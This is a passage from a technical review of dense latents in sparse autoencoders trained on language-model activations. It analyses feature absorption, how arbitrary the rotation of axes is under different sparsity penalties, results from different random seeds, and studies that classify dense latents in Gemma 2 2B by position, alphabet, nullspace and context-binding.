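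Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the second feature occurred with the first 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The first feature's latent was 1.00 when only the first feature was on, but 0.67 when both were on. In another variant, the first feature's value varied slightly from token to token. Its latent then stayed weakly active on many tokens that had both features, because the second feature's latent could supply only a fixed amount of the first feature. For the same reason, a dense feature whose strength varies a lot would probably keep a dense latent, while rarer latents would absorb whatever part of it was predictable from their own activity.

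*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* relies on the same reduction in the penalty for its argument about common combinations. But absorption differs from the freedom to rotate that always-on, independent features have. When several sets of axes have the same penalty, the random seed can decide which set the autoencoder learns. Absorption gives one particular skewed set a lower penalty than the true one, so we would expect autoencoders trained from different seeds to learn the same skew. Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough to show that the axes are right.

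In a third, intermediate case, feature 2 still occurs only with feature 1, but their strengths vary independently. The tokens with feature 1 alone fix the first axis at v₁. When both features are on, both axes are active whatever the direction of the second, so the average number of active latents is always 1.9. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK autoencoders can be nearly identifiable, but they exclude this case by assuming that no two latents always occur together. They also assume a nonzero chance that two randomly drawn tokens share no active latents, which a single always-on latent would make impossible.

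### Relaxing the assumptions

An exact count of active latents penalizes a one-degree rotation as much as a 45-degree rotation, since any leak makes a latent active. Real autoencoders, however, remove small values. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and the only active feature has a value of 5. If we rotate two perpendicular axes together, the second latent stays off until the rotation reaches about 11.5 degrees. Until then, the rotation is penalized only through reconstruction error, which comes from the leaked amount that the threshold removes.

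In both TopK and JumpReLU training, the encoder and decoder vectors learn only from reconstruction error. Rotating the axes of rare features slightly causes a small error on every token where one of them is on, and training can reduce that error by rotating the axes back. If two features are always on, with values well above the threshold on every token, a rotation that keeps them there causes no error, so training doesn't correct it. For features that are on 90% of the time, the true axes may use slightly fewer active latents than rotated ones, but the decoder vectors get no direct signal from that count.

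Imperfect reconstruction also means that even a perfectly stable set of directions would not always determine which latents should be active. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some sets of decoder vectors, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs.

A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active latents at k, so the choice of axes can affect only the error. If n features are always on and their values are always among the k largest, they use n latents on any axes, and the error is the same. The axes can matter when k is too small to represent every active feature. Suppose only one latent is available for two always-on features, and the autoencoder keeps the larger value. With Gaussian values of equal variance, the average squared error is 0.36 on any perpendicular axes. With Laplace values, it is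 0.50 on the true axes and 1.00 after a 45° rotation. With uniform values, it is 0.17 on the true axes and 0.08 after the rotation. When k is too small, TopK therefore favours the true axes for Laplace values, the rotated axes for uniform values and neither for Gaussian values, as an L1 penalty does.

Absorption also occurs when the method changes. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents per token over a batch, on twelve perpendicular features. They set the limit to two. One feature was on 40% of the time, a second was on only when the first was, and then 60% of the time, and the other ten were each on 15% of the time. Representing every feature separately would take an average of 2.14 active latents, slightly more than the limit. Absorption lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the limit, and they found absorption in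 the trained autoencoder.

The assumption of one antipodal pair per dimension can also fail, because an autoencoder may have spare latents. For two always-on Gaussian features with equal variance, the average L1 penalty with two lines is 1.60. If the autoencoder had a line in nearly every direction of the plane, it could represent each activation with one latent, and the penalty would fall to the average length of the activation, 1.25. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that extra directions improve on a basis, and the cause is similar. An L1 penalty shrinks the value on each axis of a d-dimensional subspace, and the errors add up to a leftover vector along a diagonal, which a spare latent can reduce.

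The same paper estimates that this process would stop only when the number of lines was on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1), where t is the length of the activations in the subspace. If t is ten times λ, that is around ten lines for a plane but around 10¹⁹ for a 20-dimensional subspace. An autoencoder could split a dense subspace of very few dimensions into latents that are each active in only a narrow range of directions, but it could not come close to doing so for a subspace of many dimensions. The effect may therefore remove some dense features from the set of dense latents, but it can't restore the true axes of those that remain.

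The last assumption in these calculations is that there is no decoder bias. Adding one changes the L1 comparison a great deal, because the bias represents the constant part of each feature without a penalty. Suppose two always-on Gaussian features each have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Without a bias, the L1 penalty is 10 on the true axes and 7.87 on axes rotated by 45°, because one rotated axis lies along the average activation and carries nearly all of it. With a bias equal to the average, the penalty is 1.60 on both, so they tie again. Subtracting the bias also makes a variable that was always positive take both signs, so it is represented by an antipodal pair.

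In the example of features that occur together, the bias removes the skew. Feature 1 equals 1 on every token, so the bias can represent it. If the bias is v₁ + v₂, the autoencoder needs only one latent, pointing along −v₂, which is active on the 10% of tokens where feature 2 is missing. The average number of active latents per token is then 0.1, and the latent lies on a true axis, though it detects the absence of the feature. The proof of absorption by Chanin and colleagues also leaves out biases. In their experiments, the general feature was off on most tokens, so a bias could not have replaced it, but a bias could largely replace a feature that is always on with nearly constant strength.

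Whether the skew returns depends on how the strengths vary. Suppose each feature's strength, when it is on, varies independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Without a bias, the L1 penalty is 1.90 on the true axes and 1.67 on the tilted ones. With a bias of v₁ + v₂, it is 0.58 on the true axes and 0.86 on the tilted ones, so the true axes now have the lower penalty. But if the two features always have the same strength when both are on, and that strength varies from token to token, no constant can replace either of them. The true axes then need 1.9 active latents without a bias, the tilted axes need 1.0, and adding a bias can't bring the count below 1.0.

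## Evidence that the dense subspace is real and its axes are not fixed

If training determines the dense subspace but not its axes, two autoencoders that start from different random weights should learn the same subspace but different individual dense latents. We would expect both to differ if dense latents were noise from the training procedure, and both to match if dense latents corresponded to true features. There is good evidence that the subspace comes from the model. The evidence that its axes vary is much weaker, because most studies of random seeds look at all latents together, and dense latents are a tiny minority.

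### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents reappear after the dense subspace is removed from a model's activations. They trained TopK autoencoders on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25), using a billion tokens of web text, and measured densities on another 100 million. They then projected the span of the dense latents' decoder vectors out of every activation and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the span of the decoder vectors of an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

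At both sizes, the autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, far fewer than the original or the control. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same result from its own version of the experiment.

Almost no dense latents appeared in the retrained autoencoders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces them from any data. A TopK autoencoder has k places to fill on every token, and it might fill some of them with always-active latents when nothing more useful is available. But the retrained autoencoders would have had just as many places to fill, so dense latents should have appeared in them too.

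The control is weaker than it looks because it matches the number of latents but not the variance removed. A latent with a density of 0.3 contributes 300 times as much to the average squared size of the reconstruction as one with a density of 0.001 and the same typical value when active. So removing the dense subspace probably removed much more of the activations' variance than the control did, even though the control probably removed more dimensions. Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, so a hundred of them may span little more than fifty dimensions, while a hundred ordinary latents would span close to a hundred. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether dense latents depend on particular features or just on the directions with the most variance.

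The result also fits any explanation that attributes the dense latents to the activations. If 20 dimensions of the residual stream contained only large Gaussian noise, an autoencoder would learn dense latents for them because that would greatly reduce its error, and removing the noise would eliminate those latents. The same would happen if the 20 dimensions held 500 rare features. Removing a subspace also has the same effect whichever axes the latents use. The experiment is therefore evidence for a dense subspace in the model, but not for dense features, interpretable features or any particular axes.

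Sun and colleagues ran this test only at layer 25, which is atypical. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, and some of those at layer 25 relate to choosing the next token's first letter. The test might give a different result in the middle layers, although the activations there also have a distinctive dense subspace.

In the same experiment, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps in every configuration and stayed stable. Dense latents are therefore not a sign that training stopped too early, and they don't build up through noise late in training. But an autoencoder that fell into a poor solution early and never left it would produce the same curve. The count also can't show whether the axes settled, because they could keep rotating while the number of dense latents stayed the same.

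### Antipodal pairs

Gao and colleagues had taken near-opposite partners among the densest latents as a possible symptom of failed optimisation. To find out how common such partners are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score,

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where eᵢ and dᵢ are the latent's encoder and decoder vectors and cos is their cosine similarity. If another latent has nearly opposite vectors, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. For example, two cosines of −0.95, or angles of about 162 degrees, give a score of 0.90. With random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a typical score would be below 0.01.

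A near-duplicate would also score high, since two positive cosines have a positive product. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in a JumpReLU autoencoder at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B and in TopK autoencoders for its layer 25 and for layer 11 of GPT-2, so it doesn't belong to one model or training method. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, describes the same pairing and adds that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance in the residual stream. (The later study by Sun and colleagues found this to be only partly true. One pair usually matched the first principal direction, but the other dense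 latents did not lie mainly in the top five.)

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token, as we would expect if one represents the positive values of a quantity and the other the negative values. This makes optimisation failure a less natural explanation, because the latents don't duplicate or cancel each other.

However, pairing doesn't show which lines the autoencoder has learned. In a dense subspace whose features take both positive and negative values, a line halfway between two features also has values of both signs, so it would need a pair of latents too. The same is true of a line through Gaussian noise. The antipodality score also ignores the angles between different pairs, so it can't show whether the autoencoder uses one line per dimension or several.

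Some dense latents have no antipodal partner. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, and their antipodality scores vary widely. A single latent can represent a quantity that is never negative, so a missing partner may reflect how a feature's values are distributed.

### The decoder bias

Some dense latents also point along the decoder bias, the constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. Sun and colleagues compared each layer's decoder vectors with that layer's bias and found a group of dense latents with high absolute cosine similarity to it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes this similarity as unique to dense latents.

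Always-on features could produce it, because the bias can absorb the constant part of their values. If m dense features have average values μ₁, …, μₘ along the directions v₁, …, vₘ, that part is μ₁v₁ + … + μₘvₘ. If the directions are perpendicular and we ignore everything else in the bias, the cosine between feature i's direction and the bias is

μᵢ / √(μ₁² + … + μₘ²).

A cosine near 1 means a single direction supplies most of the constant part. With twenty features of equal average strength, each would have a cosine of only 0.22.

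That direction could be a true feature with an unusually large average, or a mixture of features. In the earlier example of two always-on features with mean 5, an axis along the average activation had a lower L1 penalty than the true axes when there was no bias. If the bias starts near zero, latents would have to reconstruct the average early in training, and one of them might align with it and stay aligned after the bias has learned to reconstruct it instead. Sun and colleagues don't test what causes the alignment they report, so it fits a skewed basis about as well as it fits aligned features.

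### Three groups of layers

If the dense subspace is a property of the model, autoencoders for neighbouring layers should have similar dense subspaces, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. For every pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B, they took each layer's latents with density above 0.2 and computed the median principal angle between the two subspaces these latents span.

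The layers fell into three groups. Layers 0 to 4 shared one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared another, and the last few layers differed sharply from the earlier ones. The same groups appeared at a density threshold of 0.1, with less overlap. When the researchers instead took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, the median angle was close to 90 degrees for every pair of layers.

The random control doesn't rule out similarity caused by shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them it had initialized every Gemma Scope autoencoder with the same random seed. Latent 500 at layer 12 and latent 500 at layer 13 were therefore initialized similarly and might have ended up alike for that reason. Two random sets of 100 latents out of 16,384 have only 0.6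 index numbers in common on average, too few for the control to detect this effect.

The shared seed probably doesn't explain the dense overlap, though. Sun and colleagues list eleven antipodal pairs from layers 12 to 17 that they studied in a steering experiment, and no index number occurs in more than one pair. If the seed had caused the overlap, we would expect some numbers to repeat. More likely, the residual stream carries the same dense content through the middle of the model, and each autoencoder learns it separately. A better control would still match individual non-dense latents to their closest counterparts in the next layer, since rare features can also persist from layer to layer.

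### Dense latents from different seeds

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the dense subspace is robust to the autoencoder's initialization seed but the individual dense latents are not. This comparison bears most directly on the linear combination hypothesis, because we would expect this result if the axes were free to rotate. The result would be surprising if each dense latent matched a true feature, unless the model had more dense features than the autoencoder could represent and the autoencoder learned different ones with each seed.

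The abstract gives no principal angles, cosines or number of seeds, and Sun and colleagues don't compare seeds in their longer study. We therefore can't tell whether the latents turned by 20 degrees or 80, or whether a few pairs stayed in place while others moved. A subspace that holds many rare features could produce the same pattern, because an autoencoder with too few latents would have many equally good ways to cover it.

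Agreement on the subspace also doesn't prove that it contains features. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder in which more than half of the latents fell in a cluster that activated extremely rarely, and almost all the latents in that cluster had the same encoder direction. The direction recurred across seeds, which suggested that it reflected the model and wasn't just an artefact of the autoencoder, but attempts to interpret it failed. A recurring direction must come from something the runs share, and they share the training method as well as the model and the data.

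### Seed studies of the whole dictionary

Paulo and Belrose measured how much of an entire dictionary stays the same when the random seed changes. Most of their experiments used TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

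They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a unique latent in another, using an algorithm that maximises the total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds shared 42% of their latents, and the figure fell to 30% for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

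The most frequently active of these latents had a counterpart in all eight other autoencoders, and the least active had a counterpart in none. EleutherAI had described the same tendency in an earlier post on three Pythia autoencoders. If this tendency held for dense latents, it would contradict the workshop paper.

However, both sources report that a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than latents that every seed had found, and Paulo and Belrose describe the relation between frequency and similarity as non-monotonic. The EleutherAI post adds that the latents with the worst explanation scores had low similarity between seeds, and that low-scoring latents tended to be more active. So some frequent, poorly explained latents change with the seed, while other frequent latents appear in every seed.

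Frequent latents are also a much broader group than dense latents. The average density in dictionaries of this size is about 0.001, so a latent active on 1% of tokens is already unusually active. Sun and colleagues' counts for one layer-25 autoencoder imply only about a hundred dense latents out of 16,384, and that layer has many of them. A trend across tens of thousands of latents is weak evidence about so small a group. Paulo and Belrose also worked mostly with feedforward outputs, whereas the studies of dense latents use the residual stream.

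EleutherAI's post attributed the frequent latents that seeds did not share to feature splitting and absorption, with different seeds absorbing different features. Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is probably not the main cause of seed dependence, because it gets worse as autoencoders become sparser and train for longer, while the overlap between seeds increased in both cases. They found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though the available measure was not designed for feedforward outputs.

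The effect of sparsity fits the calculations in the previous section. If sparsity fixes the axes, allowing more active latents should make them less fixed. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds at higher k, as this predicts. They also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more similar to one another than TopK ones were.

### Rare latents that share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each latent depends on the random seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. All the runs used the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most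 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

The unstable latents were mostly rare, with an average density of 0.18%, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Descriptions written by a language model tended to tie them to spelling, such as particular letters at the start of a word. Masking a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to make up for the unstable latents' lower density.

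As a group, though, the unstable latents were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors and applied it to an autoencoder trained from another seed. It did almost as well there as on the first autoencoder, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) that levelled off at around 0.7. If a tenth of the latents were unstable, labelling all of them unstable would score about 0.18. The leading directions of one seed's unstable latents also accounted for nearly as much of another seed's unstable latents as the second seed's own leading directions did.

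The unstable latents occupy a large subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its size by effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of vectors fills and gives less weight to those it fills weakly. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical vector, so agreement between seeds is informative mainly for the first few dozen directions. This large subspace is very different from a dense subspace of perhaps fifty dimensions that is active on nearly every token.

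Two more results suggest that the unstable latents are useful. The researchers built new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of many runs and trained them briefly. These dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as the originals, but during training some latents drifted towards directions that fewer seeds had found, presumably because this reduced the error. With longer training of the original autoencoders, up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

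### The synthetic model

To test whether a crowded subspace is enough to cause such instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. Autoencoders from different seeds recovered the eighty generic features almost perfectly, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features less well. The subspaces these latents spanned were clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

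However, the features in the plane are not dense. If all features are equally likely to occur, each is active in only 8% of the activations, but at least one of the twenty is active in 84%, so the plane is active most of the time. This matches the earlier scenario of many rare features packed into a few dimensions better than it matches the linear combination hypothesis.

The runs may also have recovered the plane incompletely. If each run had covered it with two perpendicular antipodal pairs of latents, every direction in the plane would have been within 45 degrees of a latent, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, and every latent would have reappeared in every run. The reappearance rate was 25%, so the latents left much of the plane uncovered or pointed partly out of it.

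The data still contained information about the individual features. The researchers selected activations in which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. When only one of the twenty features was present, the remainder was close to that feature's true direction, and grouping the remainders into twenty clusters recovered some of the directions. They present this as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because it requires knowing how many features there are, and dictionaries with the corrected directions did not reconstruct the activations any better. It also requires examples in which the other features in the subspace are off, which do not exist if those features are always on.

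### Whether the seed results conflict

The 0.7 threshold makes these studies hard to compare with the workshop paper, because a latent can rotate by about 45 degrees and still count as the same latent. Suppose two autoencoders cover the same dense subspace with perpendicular lines, with an antipodal pair of latents on each line, and the second set of lines is a random rotation of the first. The table shows how many latents would still have a match with a cosine above 0.7.

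| Dimensions free to rotate | Latents with a match above 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | under 1% |

If dense features could rotate freely only within groups of two or three, perhaps because the features in each group have similar statistics, nearly every dense latent would count as shared even though its axis was arbitrary. The threshold for counting a latent as shared does detect rotation in higher dimensions. So the finding that the most frequent latents are usually shared is evidence against free rotation in a large subspace, but not in a small one.

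By the same calculation, a latent that rotates at random in ten dimensions would reappear in about 16% of runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues would class it as neither stable nor unstable. Almost 40% of their GPT-2 latents fall into this middle group, which they leave out of most of their comparisons.

Few dense latents can be in the unstable group. A tenth of 16,384 latents is about 1,600, and at an average density of 0.18% they contribute a total of about 2.9 active latents per token. At most nine of them can therefore have a density of 30%, even if the others are never active. Any further latents of that density in this autoencoder must reappear in more than 5% of runs. Those latents could still be free to rotate within a handful of dimensions.

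In Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 4.2% of latents were unstable at layer 7, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.5% at layer 18, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. These overall figures don't establish whether the dense latents are unstable. Even 0.5% is about 80 latents, which might include many of the layer's dense latents or none.

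These results mostly measure different things, so they and the workshop paper's finding could all be correct. Rare latents and dense latents may also become unstable for different reasons. Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability by giving more weight to errors in low-variance directions, although overall reconstruction became much worse. This suggests that many of their unstable latents vary with the seed because they have little effect on the training loss. An always-on latent with large values has a large effect on the loss, so if its axis varies, this is more likely because other axes reconstruct the same activations equally well.

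The stability of latents also depends on the training method. In GPT-2 autoencoders with about 60 active latents per token, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 9.8% of latents were unstable under TopK, 3.4% under JumpReLU and 0.3% under an L1 penalty, though the L1 autoencoder explained less of the variance (83% against 89% for TopK). An L1 penalty can favor particular axes even for always-on features, so it may well hold dense latents in place where TopK would let them rotate. But those axes need not be the true ones, so a dense latent that appears under every seed in L1 training could be a true feature or the same mixture of features each time.

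## What individual dense latents have been found to represent

Some dense latents have a clear meaning, which would be rare if every dense latent were a blend of many features. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using one Gemma Scope autoencoder per layer, each with about 16,000 latents. Each class has an automated test with a cutoff that they judged reasonable for plotting how the classes change from layer to layer.

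| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the activation's projection onto the decoder vector and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | Share of steering-induced changes in the generated text that go in the intended direction | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector's length that lies in ten directions with little effect on token scores | Above 0.2 |
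| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 0.9 |
| Meaningful-word | How well a token's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents, by their own count. A few latents passed two tests, and the researchers assigned each of these to the class whose test they trusted more, using a fixed order. A latent that passes a test has the property tested for, but its axis may still not coincide with a true feature. For each class, we therefore need to know whether a mixture of features could also have passed.

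### Alphabet latents

Latents close to the model's output have the clearest meanings. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by its unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Multiplying a latent's decoder vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the latent promotes and which it suppresses. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents for which nearly all of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character. Of these latents, 21 are dense, and they make up a fifth of the dense latents at that layer. For one of them, 99 of the 100 tokens start with T.

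A decoder vector halfway between the directions for two letters, such as R and M, would fail this test because both letters would appear among its top tokens. A mixture could pass only if its other components were small or had little effect on token scores. The alphabet latents are therefore one of the strongest cases for alignment, at least of their decoder vectors.

Their activation values are harder to interpret. The latent for U is active on 11% of tokens and the one for R on 16%, far more than the share of English words that start with those letters, so these latents can't be active only when the next word starts with their letter. They may represent how strongly the model expects the letter, or they may suppress it in most places. The test uses only the decoder vector, so it can't determine which.

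The alphabet latents are also an easy case for alignment. The seven dense examples that Sun and colleagues list have densities between 0.11 and 0.16, just above the threshold, where sparsity still strongly favors the right axes. By the counting formula given earlier, if ten independent features were each active on 15% of tokens, the wrong axes would activate more than five times as many latents as the right ones. The linear combination hypothesis concerns features that are active most of the time, so we would expect the alphabet latents to be aligned even if the hypothesis were true.

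### The pair that regulates confidence

Another 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 point partly into the unembedding matrix's "quasi-nullspace", a set of directions in which the residual stream can be large while hardly changing any token's score directly. Sun and colleagues measured what fraction of each encoder vector's length lay in the ten directions with the least effect. Only 0.4% of all latents at that layer passed the cutoff of 0.2, but three quarters of those were dense.

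A random vector in this 2,304-dimensional space would have about 0.07 of its length in any ten given directions, so 0.2 is well above chance. But a latent at 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length in those directions. The test therefore shows that a latent has an unusually large component in a certain subspace, but not whether its axis within that subspace is the right one.

Sun and colleagues tested what these latents do by replacing the activation's component along each decoder vector with a constant and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely. They chose latents whose encoders have more than 0.3 of their length in the ten directions, taking one from each antipodal pair, and compared them with 50 random latents. Some had a much larger effect than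 the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. The combined value of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner also correlates strongly with the entropy of the predictions.

The effect depends on RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of an activation that affects token scores has length 3 and the part in the quasi-nullspace has length 4. The whole activation then has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the part that affects token scores to 0.6. If we remove the quasi-nullspace part first, the remaining part has length 1 after rescaling. The differences between token scores are then two thirds larger, so the model becomes more confident and entropy falls. In the experiment, removing the component along the pair did lower entropy, and freezing the scaling factor at its original value substantially reduced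 this effect.

This is good evidence that the pair has a function in the model, but weaker evidence about its axis, because RMSNorm responds only to the total length of the activation. A component of length 4 in the quasi-nullspace has the same effect whichever way it points. Better evidence for alignment is that other latents in the same subspace had a negligible effect on entropy, whereas randomly rotated axes would probably have spread the effect over several latents. Even then, the axis might only be the direction in which the quasi-nullspace part of the activation varies most. Sun and colleagues speculate that the latents with little effect carry other signals, such as one linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their content.

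### Position in the text

The best sign of mixing comes from latents that track position. Sun and colleagues looked for them in 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They measured the projection of the activation onto the latent's decoder vector instead of the latent's value, because they expected the direction to carry the information even where the value falls below the latent's threshold. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model.

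Latents that correlate strongly with the distance from the last full stop also correlate strongly with the distance from the last newline. Sun and colleagues therefore suspected that these latents combine two features, but they also point out that full stops and newlines are correlated in text, which would produce some of the overlap even if each latent represented only one feature.

If sentences end at random and, on average, every third sentence ends a paragraph, the rank correlation between the distance from the last sentence break and the distance from the last paragraph break is 0.43. A latent that perfectly tracked sentence position and nothing else would therefore pass the test for paragraph position. If all sentences had the same length and every paragraph had exactly three, the correlation would be 0.33, just too low to pass. Web text has many short paragraphs, which raise the correlation.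 We would therefore expect roughly this much overlap with or without mixing.

Individual latents give slightly better clues. In layer 5, latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Its activation did not change when researchers inserted extra newlines for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks rather than distance from a newline. Latent 4341, in the same layer, responds to the beginnings of sentences and also responds strongly to topic sentences. It could be a blend of sentence position and paragraph position, since topic sentences usually open paragraphs, or a single feature for how much a sentence introduces.

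The latents for distance from the start of the text raise fewer doubts, because in a passage of 1,024 tokens this distance is only weakly related to the distance from the last full stop. Sun and colleagues also compare them to position neurons that earlier work found in language models, and those neurons make it more likely that the model has a feature of this kind. It is less certain that a single latent represents only this feature, because with a correlation of 0.4, much of the latent's activation could depend on other things.

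### Parts of speech

Many dense latents in the early layers respond to what kind of word a token belongs to. Sun and colleagues recorded which latents were active on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with a part-of-speech label on every word. They scored how well each label predicted a latent's activity using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Single categories such as verbs predicted activity poorly, but merging nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words" gave scores of about 0.8 for many latents.

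For a yes-or-no predictor, a score of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which the latent is active are meaningful words and 80% of the other tokens are not. Proper nouns may account for some of the remaining errors, judging by one antipodal pair in layer 2. Latent 15089 is active on words with a lot of meaning, while its partner, 13092, is active on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns. Proper nouns are in the merged category of meaningful words, so the pair misclassifies them.

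This division could come from a mixture of two features, one for content words and one for proper nouns. A line that combined the first with the negative of the second would put ordinary nouns at one end and names at the other, near the function words. Latent 7507 in layer 3 is selectively active on proper nouns, which is some evidence that they have their own feature. But the model may instead have a single feature that divides words in a way grammar has no name for. Researchers chose the linguistic category, so a latent that fits it poorly may still fit the model well.

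Many of these latents, like the alphabet latents, have modest densities. The number of latents just above the density thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 rises and falls sharply between layers 0 and 4, largely because of part-of-speech latents. There are no such spikes at 0.2 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to variation in autoencoder training.

### The direction of greatest variance

The pair of latents that usually lies close to the first principal component passes a geometric test, but the researchers could not immediately interpret it or place it in any of their other classes. At layer 12, changing the dictionary size or the average number of active latents neither removed such latents nor significantly increased their number.

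This axis is therefore not arbitrary, but it need not be a true feature. If several true features overlap or are correlated, the direction of greatest variance will usually be a mixture of them. The match is also loose, because a cosine of 0.75 allows an angle of up to 41 degrees. Of the six classes, this one provides the least evidence of alignment.

### Latents whose topic changes with the document

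In the middle layers, some dense latents are active on long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject differs from document to document. In an article about a casino, one latent in layer 12 was active on facts about the casino, and its antipodal partner was active on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two latents seemed to separate health care from a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents because they hypothesize that the model uses the direction as a register for whichever concept is currently active.

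They tested this by steering. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of web text and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active for five or more tokens in a row. The model then continued the text, and a second language model judged which latent's phrases the continuation resembled more, with "unclear" as a third option. They repeated this while pushing the activation towards one latent of the pair, with a strength of twice that latent's earlier value in the text. They measured success as the share of changed judgements that moved in the direction of the push.

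For one pair in layer 13 the share was 81.5%, and for one in layer 12 it was 76.5%. If pushing had no consistent effect, the share would be about half. The researchers considered only pairs with at least 40 changed judgements. If those judgements were independent, chance would produce a share above 75% in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. The steered texts were also specific. After the casino article, the model wrote about who owned the casino when pushed towards one latent, and about a company looking for a buyer when pushed towards the other.

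For the eleven most successful pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with phrases from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the phrases came from other texts. Similarly, one latent mentioned earlier was described in terms of a particular band or book series within a single document, but as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" across several.

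These rates are less informative than the contrast suggests. A continuation about a casino is hard to match with phrases from unrelated articles, almost regardless of what the latent represents. Sun and colleagues also give no comparable rate for ordinary latents with fixed meanings, and they acknowledge that explanations of any latent may fit one context too closely.

A mixture could behave in the same way as a register. Suppose a latent blends ten features. Within any one article, most of the ten hardly vary, so the latent's activation follows the one or two that do, and its meaning seems specific. In the next article, other features vary and the meaning changes. Steering would still work within each article, because moving along the latent's axis would change the feature that mattered there. The experiment therefore shows that these latents have a causal role in the model, but not whether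 their axes are the true ones.

### Readings outside the taxonomy

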